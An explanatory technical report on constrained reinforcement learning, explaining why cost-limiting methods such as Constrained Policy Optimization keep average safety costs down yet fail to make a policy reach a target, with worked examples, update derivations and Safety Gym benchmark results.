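# Why constrained policy optimisation can limit cumulative safety costs but often fails to make a policy reach a target

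## What is the difference between limiting a cost and requiring arrival?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by trial and error, acting, observing what follows and receiving a numerical score. Constrained reinforcement learning also restricts the behaviour the system learns. A delivery robot, for instance, should score as highly as it can on its deliveries without using more than a certain amount of battery charge. Many methods, including Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, handle restrictions that take the form of a budget, where a quantity adds up while the system runs and its average total must stay under a limit. Engineers usually also want the robot to reach the loading dock. This requirement is a restriction too, but it behaves quite differently from a budget, even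 though it looks at first like one in reverse.

### States, policies and rollouts

At each time step t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the environment is in a state s_t, which for a robot might consist of its position, speed and remaining charge. The learner, or agent, takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that scores what just happened. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Today it is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's numbers. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use chess to explain when this way of learning makes sense. Everyone knows what winning is, but few people know how to win, and a program can learn how by playing many games.

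A rollout, or trajectory, is one run of a policy from a start state to the end of the episode. Rollouts of the same policy generally differ because the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, the environment may also be random, and the start state often varies.

The return of a rollout is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Discounting keeps the return finite even when a rollout never ends, but it also makes a late arrival at a goal count for less than an early one. The expected return is the average over the rollouts the policy could produce, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises it. This set-up is called a Markov decision process, where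 "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number to every step, the cost c(s, a), and a limit d on its total. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, state the problem in what is now the usual form:

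maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d.

E stands for the expectation, which is the average over rollouts. The cost can be energy, wear, delay, or a 1 for every step when something dangerous happens and a 0 otherwise. A problem may have several costs, each with its own limit.

The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as one controller with several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput, where the designer minimises one cost subject to inequalities on the others. One of the book's worked cases is the control of flow and service in a single-server queue. An earlier paper, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996), shows that if any policy satisfies all M constraints of a discounted problem, then some best policy needs at most M more actions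 than a policy without randomness. With one constraint, therefore, the agent may have to choose randomly between two actions in one state, but it can act predictably in all the others.

An optimal policy may need to choose actions at random because the constraint applies to an expected value. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, illustrates this with two states, left and right. From the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second, constrained reward. On the right it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts (the discount factor is zero), and the second reward must average at least zero. Requiring a minimum reward is equivalent to limiting a cost, with the sign changed.

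Suppose three quarters of rollouts start on the left and the rest start on the right. The best policy then moves right from the left start with probability 1/3. Rollouts from the left average −1/3 on the constrained reward and those from the right score +1, so the overall average is 3/4 × (−1/3) + 1/4 × 1 = 0. If the two starts are equally likely, the policy can move right from the left start every time. Every rollout from the left then scores −1 and every rollout from the right scores +1. The average is still zero, so the constraint holds even though half of the rollouts score below zero.

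Whether limiting an average is acceptable depends on what the cost measures. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez illustrate cumulative constraints with an electric car whose energy use must stay within the battery's capacity until it reaches a charging station or home. An average over trips would express this requirement poorly, because a car that runs out of charge on some trips can still have a good average if it has plenty left on others. They therefore also list limits on the probability that the total exceeds a threshold, and instantaneous constraints, which must hold at each time step. For an electricity bill or gearbox wear, limiting the average is sensible, and this is the form of constraint that CMDP methods such as CPO handle.

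### Targets, hitting times and deadlines

To require arrival, the designer first marks out a target set, a collection of states that count as having arrived. The hitting time T of a rollout is the first step at which its state lies in the target set, and T is infinite if that never happens. A reach requirement is then

P(T < ∞) ≥ p,

where P is the probability over the policy's rollouts and p is a threshold that the designer picks, say 0.9. A version with a deadline of N steps reads P(T ≤ N) ≥ p. It is the more demanding of the two for the same p, because every rollout that arrives by step N also arrives eventually.

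Most applications also restrict how a policy may reach its target. A reach-avoid requirement adds an unsafe set and counts a rollout as a success only if it enters the target without first entering the unsafe set. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated warehouse vehicle that must reach a loading dock without hitting the people working there, while using as little battery as possible. The paper applies the threshold p separately to every state from which some policy could meet it. This is stricter than the usual CMDP constraint, which averages over start states and so lets easy starts make up for bad ones. Experiments estimate the probability of success with the reach rate, which is the share of test rollouts that enter the target set without a safety violation on the way.

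*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) formulates the deterministic problem as minimising the cost summed up to step T, subject to the state being in the goal region at T and outside the unsafe set at every step until then. The paper gives two reasons why existing reinforcement learning methods don't apply directly. The rollout length T must be optimised, rather than being fixed or infinite, and the goal condition applies only at the last step. People who want to use a CMDP method anyway tend to reward arrival and cap the cost instead. So and colleagues object that the cap is then hard to choose, because no policy can satisfy a cap that is too low, and one that is too high doesn't keep the cost down. More importantly for this report, arrival is no longer a constraint. The reward encourages it, but a policy that never arrives can still satisfy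 the cap.

Berducci and Grosu make the same division between what to cap and what to reward, and the two kinds of requirement look very similar in their notation. Each requirement is a function that takes a whole episode and returns true or false. "Ensure p" is true if the condition p holds at every step, and "achieve p" is true if it holds at at least one step. Their test case is a cart that carries an upright pole along a track towards a target, with an obstacle hanging low enough to hit the pole. To get past, the cart has to let the pole tip, pass under the obstacle and recover before the pole falls. A cart that stands still and keeps its pole upright satisfies all the "ensure" requirements but never reaches the target.

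### An example with ten decisions

In a much simpler example, an episode has ten decisions and no discounting. At each decision, the policy advances with probability θ and otherwise stays where it is. Training can change only θ. Each advance uses one unit of energy, and the policy reaches the target only if it advances all ten times.

Each decision adds θ units of energy on average, so the expected energy over ten decisions is 10θ. Arrival requires ten advances in a row, which has probability θ^10. At θ = 0.5, the expected energy is 5 units and the probability of arrival is 1/1024.

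The policy with θ = 0.5 exactly meets a limit of 5 on expected energy. About 38 per cent of its rollouts use six units or more, but others use four or fewer, so the average stays at the limit. Energy use can also balance out within a rollout, since a unit saved at the third decision can go into an advance at the eighth without changing the total. Arrival allows no such offsetting, because each rollout counts as one if it reaches the target and zero if it does not. A rollout with nine advances therefore fails as completely as one with none, and a successful rollout has no surplus to make up for a failed one. This is true even with a threshold of p = 0.9, which tolerates one failure in ten.

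It follows that the expected energy leaves the probability of arrival wide open. If the policy may also take account of how far the rollout has come, then these three all spend 5 units on average:

| Policy | Expected energy | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Advance with probability 1/2 at every decision | 5 | 1/1024 |
| Advance at the first five decisions, then hold | 5 | 0 |
| Toss one coin at the start: heads, advance ten times; tails, never | 5 | 1/2 |

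One half is also the highest arrival probability that any policy can achieve within this energy limit. Each arrival uses ten units, so a policy that arrives with probability q uses at least 10q units on average. A cost limit can therefore prevent arrival or cap its probability, but it cannot make a policy arrive, because a policy that always holds uses no energy and satisfies any limit a designer might set.

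Average cost and the probability of arrival also increase at very different rates as θ rises. At θ = 0.9 the policy incurs an average cost of 9 units, nine tenths of the maximum, but arrives in only 35 per cent of rollouts. To arrive in 90 per cent of them it needs θ of about 0.9895, which means holding in roughly one of every 95 decisions.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists drew a related distinction for programs decades ago. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a program that stops just repeats its last state) and a property as a set of such sequences. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. The formal definitions depend on what one can tell from a finite beginning, or prefix, of the execution.

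A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. The classic violation is two processes entering at the same time a section of code that only one may occupy. This happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone. A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has at least one continuation that satisfies it. Termination is the standard example, because however long a program has been running, it could still stop at the next step.

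Under this definition, "never enter the unsafe set" is a safety property and "eventually enter the target set" is a liveness property. A robot that has wandered for a million steps without reaching the target has not violated the second, and no finite number of steps could show that it has. If the robot must instead arrive by step N, then once it has completed step N without arriving, it has violated the requirement whatever it does next, so arrival by a deadline is formally a safety property.

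Reach-avoid without a deadline combines a safety property with a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider split "until" properties, where one kind of event eventually happens and everything before it is of another kind, into these two parts. For the warehouse vehicle, the safety part is that it does not enter the unsafe set before reaching the dock, and the liveness part is that it reaches the dock. Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The division matters in practice because the two parts need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. Proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, which in the simplest case means finding a quantity that falls with every step and cannot keep falling forever.

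Alpern and Schneider's definitions need care when applied to learned policies, because they include sequences of states that the environment could never produce. For example, they allow a continuation in which a robot at the bottom of a lift shaft is at the loading dock a moment later. Similarly, in the ten-decision example, anyone who knows the rules can tell after the first hold that the episode will fail, possibly nine decisions before it ends.

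The 1985 definitions of safety and liveness also classify single executions, while a CMDP limit applies to an average over many. A hard cap on the energy of each rollout would be a safety property, because energy cannot be recovered once it is used. A cap on expected energy and the requirement P(T < ∞) ≥ p are neither safety nor liveness properties in this sense, because no single rollout can violate them. The asymmetry in the evidence still holds for probabilities, however. With a deadline of N steps, an experimenter can run a batch of rollouts for N steps and count the arrivals. Without a deadline, some rollouts are still undecided whenever the experimenter stops, so the count can only underestimate how many would eventually have arrived.

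Since training episodes nearly always end after a fixed number of steps, most reach requirements in experiments have a deadline and so count as safety properties. A method that is good at keeping costs down may still be bad at meeting these requirements. The ten-decision example has a deadline, yet a policy that tosses a fair coin at each decision arrives only about once in a thousand attempts.

### Two meanings of "reachability"

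The term "reachability constraint" can be misleading, because *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses it for a requirement that the policy never reach danger, not that it reach a target. The paper uses a function h(s) that is positive when a state violates a safety condition, and defines the safety value of a state as the largest h that the policy will encounter from that state on. The constraint requires this value to be zero or less. A policy that satisfies it has persistent safety, meaning that no state on the rollout is unsafe.

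One criticism of CMDPs is that they constrain an expected sum of costs, which spreads a moment of danger over the whole trajectory. A car has to keep its distance from other traffic at every instant, and a safe average distance does not prevent a collision. Another is that a state can be safe now without being able to stay safe. A fast car close behind an obstacle may not have hit it yet, but can no longer brake in time. Both criticisms are about avoiding unsafe states, and a car that never leaves its garage does that without reaching its destination.

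"Reachability" has a double meaning because reachability analysis, a body of methods from control theory, computes the states from which a system can enter a given set, and that set may be one to reach or one to avoid. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) describes reach-avoid as a combination of two reachability problems, in which the controller tries to reach the target set and tries not to reach the failure set.

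Hsu and colleagues explain that one cannot solve the reaching and avoiding problems separately and combine the answers. From some states, the controller can reach the target or stay out of the failure set, but not both, because the two require incompatible control signals. Other states fail a test of permanent safety but can still meet a reach-avoid requirement. For example, an aircraft low on fuel cannot stay in the air indefinitely, but it may have enough left to land at the nearest airport.

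## How does CPO keep a cumulative cost under its limit?

CPO trains a policy in rounds. In each round it runs the current policy, records the rewards and costs, and uses them to choose a slightly different policy for the next round. The cost limit applies to the new policy, which has not run yet, so CPO has to predict its cost from the current policy's rollouts and keep the two policies similar enough for the prediction to hold. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) prove how large the prediction error can be and build the method around that result. They wanted the policy to stay at least roughly within the limit throughout training, because a robot that learns by trial and error can do damage long before it has finished learning.

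### Predicting the cost of a new policy

The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is the extra expected cost, from state s onward, of taking action a and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. It is positive for actions with a higher expected cost than the policy's average in that state and negative for actions with a lower expected cost. Averaged over the policy's own choice of actions, it is zero.

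In the ten-decision example, where θ is the probability of advancing, advancing does not affect how much energy the policy uses later. The cost advantage of advancing is therefore 1 − θ, because it uses one unit where the policy uses θ on average, and the cost advantage of holding is −θ. If a new policy advances with probability φ, its average advantage per decision is φ(1 − θ) − (1 − φ)θ, which simplifies to φ − θ. Over ten decisions, the predicted change in expected energy is 10(φ − θ), which equals the actual change.

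For a discounted problem, write J_C for a policy's expected discounted cost, π for the current policy and π′ for the new one. The difference in cost is then

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states that π′ visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions it takes there. This formula is exact, but CPO cannot use it directly. Rollouts of the current policy give estimates of its advantages, but they don't show how often the new policy will visit each state. CPO substitutes the current policy's visits, and accounts for the new policy's actions by weighting each recorded action by π′(a|s)/π(a|s), the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

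The result is a surrogate, an estimate used in place of the true cost. It has the same value and gradient as the true cost at the current policy, so it is accurate for small policy changes. In the ten-decision example, the surrogate is exact because a decision's cost does not depend on the state the policy has reached. But a robot that learns to drive slightly faster may end up in parts of a room that the old policy rarely visited, where the costs are different. CPO predicts the new policy's reward in the same way, from reward advantages.

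### How wrong the prediction can be

Achiam and colleagues bound the error in two steps. Let ε_C be the largest average cost advantage, ignoring its sign, that the new policy's actions have in any state. The surrogate is then off by at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the total difference between the two policies' visit frequencies. That total difference is in turn at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the policies, which in each state is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Multiplying the two gives a maximum error of

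2γε_C/(1 − γ)² × the average total variation distance.

The factor 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps before discounting makes the rest negligible, appears twice. A changed action can alter all the states that follow it, and each of those states can add to the cost.

Training could account for this worst case by adding it to the predicted cost and subtracting the corresponding term from the predicted reward. If the first policy met the limit, every later policy would meet it too, and the reward would never fall. Achiam and colleagues derive such an update but don't use it, because with γ close to 1 the penalty is so large that the policy would barely change from round to round.

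CPO instead sets a fixed boundary on the change. It measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they differ, and solves this problem in each round:

maximise the predicted reward of π′, subject to J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and average KL(π′‖π) ≤ δ.

Here the average of A_C is over the current policy's states and the new policy's actions. The policies that satisfy the second condition form the trust region, and δ sets its size. An inequality due to Pinsker says that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which gives an average distance of at most √(δ/2) in the trust region. Substituting this into the maximum error gives CPO's bound on the new policy's cost:

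J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

The bound holds only if π′ solves the problem. If the current policy is feasible, meaning that it meets the limit, a solution must exist, because leaving the policy unchanged satisfies both conditions. If the current policy is over the limit, the trust region may contain no feasible policy, and then the bound does not apply. The bound also assumes exact advantages and costs, whereas CPO estimates them from a finite number of rollouts.

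Even when its premises hold, the bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400·ε_C. If each step costs either 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules nothing out once ε_C exceeds about 0.07. ε_C reaches that value if the new policy's choices cost 0.07 more than the old one's in even a single state. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

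Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound only slowly, because the bound depends on the square root of δ. Reducing the factor of 1,400 to 10 would require a δ of about 0.0000005. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) extends CPO to limits on the probability of a high total cost. Like CPO's bound, its bound loosens as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to compensate, and it leaves out estimation error.

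In practice the errors are usually much smaller than this worst case, partly because ε_C shrinks as the two policies become more alike. However, ε_C is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only an average. The bound is mainly a reason to take small steps, because the possible violation vanishes as the steps shrink. At the step sizes people use, it is too loose to usefully estimate how far over the limit a policy might go.

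### Computing one update

A neural network has too many parameters for CPO to solve even this problem exactly, so it approximates the reward and cost by straight lines and the KL divergence by a quadratic. With x for the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The vectors g and b are the gradients of the reward and the cost, so they point in the directions in which each rises fastest. The number c is J_C(π) − d, the amount by which the current policy's cost exceeds the limit, and it is negative when the cost is below the limit. H is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the action probabilities change as the parameters change.

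This problem has a solution of the form

x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/η,

where λ and η are multipliers, or weights, for the cost limit and the trust region. CPO finds them by solving the dual problem, which is to minimise

(q − 2λr + λ²s)/(2η) − λc + ηδ

over non-negative λ and η, with q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b. The advantage of the dual is that it has only two unknowns, however large the network is, and with a single cost there is a formula for the answer. (The 2017 paper writes ν for λ and λ for η, and its appendix drops the factor ½ from the trust region, so δ appears there where 2δ appears here.)

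If an ordinary step towards higher reward would leave the predicted cost under the limit, λ is zero and the cost doesn't affect the update. Otherwise, if the trust region also binds, the update is the sum of two moves. The first, −(c/s)H⁻¹b, brings the predicted cost exactly to the limit and uses c²/s of the available 2δ. The second uses the rest to increase the reward in a direction that doesn't change the predicted cost.

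The most that any step in the trust region can lower the predicted cost is √(2δs). If c is greater than this, no allowed step reaches the limit, and CPO takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/s)·H⁻¹b,

which lowers the cost as far as the trust region permits and ignores the reward. Achiam and colleagues justify the direction by a limiting argument. As the overlap between the trust region and the feasible policies shrinks to a single point, the ordinary update approaches this same step.

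The linear and quadratic approximations are accurate only near the current policy, so CPO uses a backtracking line search for either kind of step. It tries the full step, checks the surrogate cost and the KL divergence on the recorded rollouts, and shortens the step each time the check fails. Inverting H would take far too much computation for a large network, so CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method.

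These approximations can push the policy over the limit, which makes extra recovery steps necessary. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues that these steps are often difficult and do not always work well. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) describe CPO in practice as oscillating around the limit with a large overshoot. They attribute this to noisy estimates of the cost advantages and to the limit having no influence on the update until the policy is close to it. Their method replaces the KL divergence with a measure that becomes infinite as the policy approaches the limit, which makes the policy turn away from the limit earlier. It still includes a recovery step for policies that estimation errors have pushed over the limit.

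### An energy limit of three units

We can follow CPO by hand in the ten-decision example. Suppose the energy limit is 3 units and the policy starts at θ = 0.5. Expected energy is 10θ, or 5 units, so the violation c is 2 and the cost gradient b is 10. For a choice between two actions, H is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which equals 4 at θ = 0.5. The reward can be anything that rises with θ, such as one point per advance.

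With δ = 0.01, the trust region requires ½ × 4 × x² ≤ 0.01, so θ can change by at most about 0.071. Meeting the limit would take a change of 0.2. CPO therefore takes a recovery step to about 0.43, and the next update has to be a recovery step as well. At the third, the limit is finally within range:

| Update | θ before | Expected energy before | Largest allowed change in θ | Kind of update | θ after |
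|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 0.071 | Recovery | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 4.29 | 0.070 | Recovery | 0.359 |
| 3 | 0.359 | 3.59 | 0.068 | Ordinary, meets the limit | 0.300 |

The calculation recomputes H at each update and omits the line search, which could shorten the recovery steps a little. In the third update, CPO could lower θ to about 0.29, but it stops at 0.3 because the reward rises with θ and 0.3 is the largest value the limit allows. After that, c is zero and any step that raised the reward would break the limit, so the policy stops changing. Over these updates, its probability of reaching the target has fallen from about one in a thousand to about six in a million, but this does not affect the constraint, which limits energy.

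The policy lands exactly on the limit here because the straight-line approximation is exact. With a real robot, the expected cost doesn't change linearly with the parameters and the gradients are estimates, so the policy would land near the limit and need further corrections. The sequence of steps is the same. If a policy starts well over the limit, CPO's first updates only reduce cost, and later updates start to increase reward once a single step can reach the limit.

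### Why a cost is easy to learn from

The energy example works partly because the energy used is recorded at every decision. Ten rollouts contain a hundred decisions, and at θ = 0.5 the average energy over ten rollouts has a standard error of 0.5 units, which is accurate enough to detect a violation of 2 units. To estimate the gradient, one can multiply the energy used at each decision by the rate at which the logarithm of that action's probability changes with θ, then sum these products over the rollout. At θ = 0.5 each product is 2 for an advance and 0 for a hold. The sum averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the mean over ten rollouts estimates the gradient with a standard error of about 1.

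The estimate works even if none of these rollouts succeeds. A rollout with four advances is as informative about energy as one with seven, and comparing them shows that advancing less would use less energy. A recovery step depends only on the direction of b, so an error in b's length doesn't change the step.

Achiam and colleagues' larger experiments also produced plenty of cost data. In their Humanoid-Circle task, a simulated humanoid earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a narrow safe band. Each update used 50,000 steps from rollouts of up to 1,000 steps, so about fifty full-length rollouts could supply 50,000 observations of the cost.

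When estimating the cost gradient for their four-legged and humanoid robots, the researchers had to give less weight to costs that occurred long after an action. Without that adjustment, the estimate was much too large and CPO took unsafe steps. If a policy is over the limit and the gradient is overestimated, a step that appears to remove the whole violation removes only part of it.

Rare costs give CPO less to learn from. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps (twenty for the four-legged and humanoid robots). This made the policy more cautious and gave it a signal before any violation happened. Tangri and Calliess describe a harder case, in which the cost is 1 if a rollout's total exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise. The average of this cost equals the probability of exceeding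 the limit, so it fits the CMDP framework, but the signal is so sparse that learning from it takes a great many samples.

Staying under the limit is also easier because a policy that does very little often meets it already, like the one that always holds in the ten-decision example. A robot that stands still inside the safe band of the circle task also incurs no cost. Some methods depend on having a policy that meets the limit. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) starts from a policy known to do so, and suggests the one that minimises the constrained cost as an example.

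Doing nothing can still incur a cost. A drone uses charge even to hover, and a robot that starts the episode in a dangerous place has to move to stop the cost from accumulating. If every available policy has a cumulative cost above d, CPO can take one recovery step after another, reducing the cost each time, and never become feasible. For many limits on energy, wear or contact with hazards, though, an untrained policy reduces its cost by becoming less active.

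### Lagrangian methods

The usual alternative to CPO is simpler. A Lagrangian method applies ordinary reinforcement learning to J(π) − λJ_C(π), the expected reward minus the expected cost times a multiplier λ. After each round it also updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d)),

where K_I is a learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price for violating the constraint, which rises while the cost is over budget and can fall once the policy is safely below it. CPO has a multiplier too, but computes it from scratch in each update, while a Lagrangian method carries it over from one round to the next.

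Setting the penalty weight by hand is difficult. When Achiam and colleagues trained a four-legged robot on the circle task with a fixed penalty, a weight of 1 led to huge costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward. Researchers most often add a learned weight, called a multiplier, to one of two standard algorithms. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) limits each update in the same way as CPO but has no cost constraint. With the multiplier, it becomes TRPO-Lagrangian. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits updates more simply, by clipping the objective, and becomes PPO-Lagrangian.

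However, λ reacts late. Chow and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian policy is safe only asymptotically, with little assurance about the policies during training. In the ten-decision example, suppose that each advance earns a reward of 1, λ starts at 0 and K_I is 0.1. The first violation, of 2 units, raises λ to only 0.2. The reward for advancing outweighs the penalty until λ reaches 1, so training keeps increasing θ for several rounds although the policy is already over the limit. CPO lowers θ in its first update.

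Once λ is high enough, it tends to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) analyses this with a model in which θ and λ change continuously. In the ten-decision example, θ changes at the rate 10(1 − λ) and λ at the rate α(10θ − 3), where α plays the role of K_I. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives θ an acceleration of −100α(θ − 0.3). A weight on a frictionless spring follows the same equation, so θ swings around 0.3 and never settles. When θ comes back down to 0.3, λ is at its peak, so θ keeps falling. In other problems, the curvature of the reward and cost can provide friction, but here both are straight lines.

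In the terms of control engineering, this update is an integral controller, because it reacts to the accumulated sum of past violations. Stooke and colleagues turn it into a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·D).

Δ is the current violation, J_C − d. I is the running sum of the violations, kept at or above zero, and D is the increase in cost since the previous round, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds immediately to a violation and adds the damping that the integral term alone lacks. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still climbing towards the limit, which can prevent an overshoot. The method also divides the objective by 1 + λ, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large changes to the policy.

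Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks with hazards. Raising K_I alone reduced the swings, but the policies earned less reward because λ jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term reduced the total violation during training on all four tasks in that comparison, over a wide range of K_I, and kept the reward high.

Later researchers have had mixed results with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a competing method, reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian even after much tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which also proposes an alternative, finds that the results depend heavily on K_D. In a task where a simulated car pushes an object, lowering K_D from 1 to 0.001 increased the average cost from 35 to 121. But in a task where the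 car presses buttons, a K_D of 1 was the worst of the three values tested, with an average cost of 114 compared with 68 at 0.1.

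## How well do these methods keep cost limits in practice?

Some methods can bring a policy's average cost down to its limit on most benchmark tasks, but CPO often fails to. It stayed within its limits in the 2017 experiments that introduced it. Two years later, it exceeded them on nearly every task of a larger benchmark. Simpler Lagrangian methods mostly met the limits on that benchmark, but lost much of the reward in doing so, and nearly all of it on some tasks.

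### The experiments of 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather. In Circle, running around the circle takes the robot out of its safe band. For the humanoid robot, the circle has a radius of 10 and the band through its centre is only 5 wide, so most of the circle is outside the band. No walls keep the robot in the band, and the best route within it follows two straight lines instead of the circle. In Gather, the robot earns 10 points for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb.

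They used a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and ran every combination except the humanoid on Gather:

| Experiment | Steps per rollout | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 |

Point-Gather has a strict cost limit. The map holds two apples and eight bombs, and the policy is allowed to hit only about one bomb in every ten rollouts.

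TRPO, which ignores the cost, broke the limit on these tasks, so staying within the limit meant giving up some reward. CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all five experiments, and almost exactly to it in the two with the point mass. Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, a Lagrangian method to which they gave the same trust-region updates. Primal-dual optimisation usually ended up within the limit but often went well over or under it during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within its limit but could greatly reduce the reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to set, as the ant's results with weights of 1 and 5 showed.

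These results need two qualifications. First, in every experiment except Point-Gather, the learning curves show the actual cost plus the learned danger estimate, because CPO was limiting that sum. In a separate comparison that measured the actual cost, CPO was nearly within the limit even without the added estimate. Second, the Lagrangian method might have done better with more tuning, since its multiplier's learning rate affects how quickly it reacts, and Achiam and colleagues tried only two values, 0.001 and 0.01.

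### Safety Gym

Ray, Achiam and Amodei repeated the comparison on a much larger set of tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Achiam was also the lead author of the CPO paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is very unlikely to have weakened the study.

The Safety Gym benchmark has three robots: a simple point robot, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged robot named Doggo. Each robot has to move to a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal, depending on the task. Each combination of robot and task has one version with some hazards and one with many, which makes 18 environments. Nine more have no hazards and are for debugging. The hazards include forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The simulator rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising a route.

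Safety Gym keeps reward and cost separate. The robot earns reward for completing the task and for making progress towards it, and a new goal appears whenever it reaches the old one. The cost is 1 for each step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows unsafe interactions in 2.5 per cent of steps.

The evaluation measured each policy's average return and average cost per episode. It also measured the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps, and which reflects the harm a robot does while learning. None of these metrics measures how often a policy reaches its target.

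To average over environments, Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of PPO trained without a constraint. For the violation, they counted only the part of the average cost above the limit. A score of 0 therefore means that the method kept the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. The averages over all 18 environments at the end of training were:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
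|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed about 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost, and CPO removed about 41 per cent. CPO earned more reward but broke the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it.

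The averages don't show how much the results differed between robots. CPO's violation score was about 0.35 with the point robot and 0.36 with the car, but 1.07 with Doggo, where it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO, which had no limit. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to the limit, but its return was only 5 per cent of PPO's with TRPO-Lagrangian and zero with PPO-Lagrangian. With the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 57 per cent of PPO's.

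### Why CPO did worse

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks previously used to test CPO. They acknowledge that their result contradicts the one from 2017. They ran each experiment with only three random seeds, tuned the methods by hand and left out CPO's learned danger estimate. Leaving out the estimate probably made CPO look somewhat worse, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because CPO nearly kept its limits without it in 2017.

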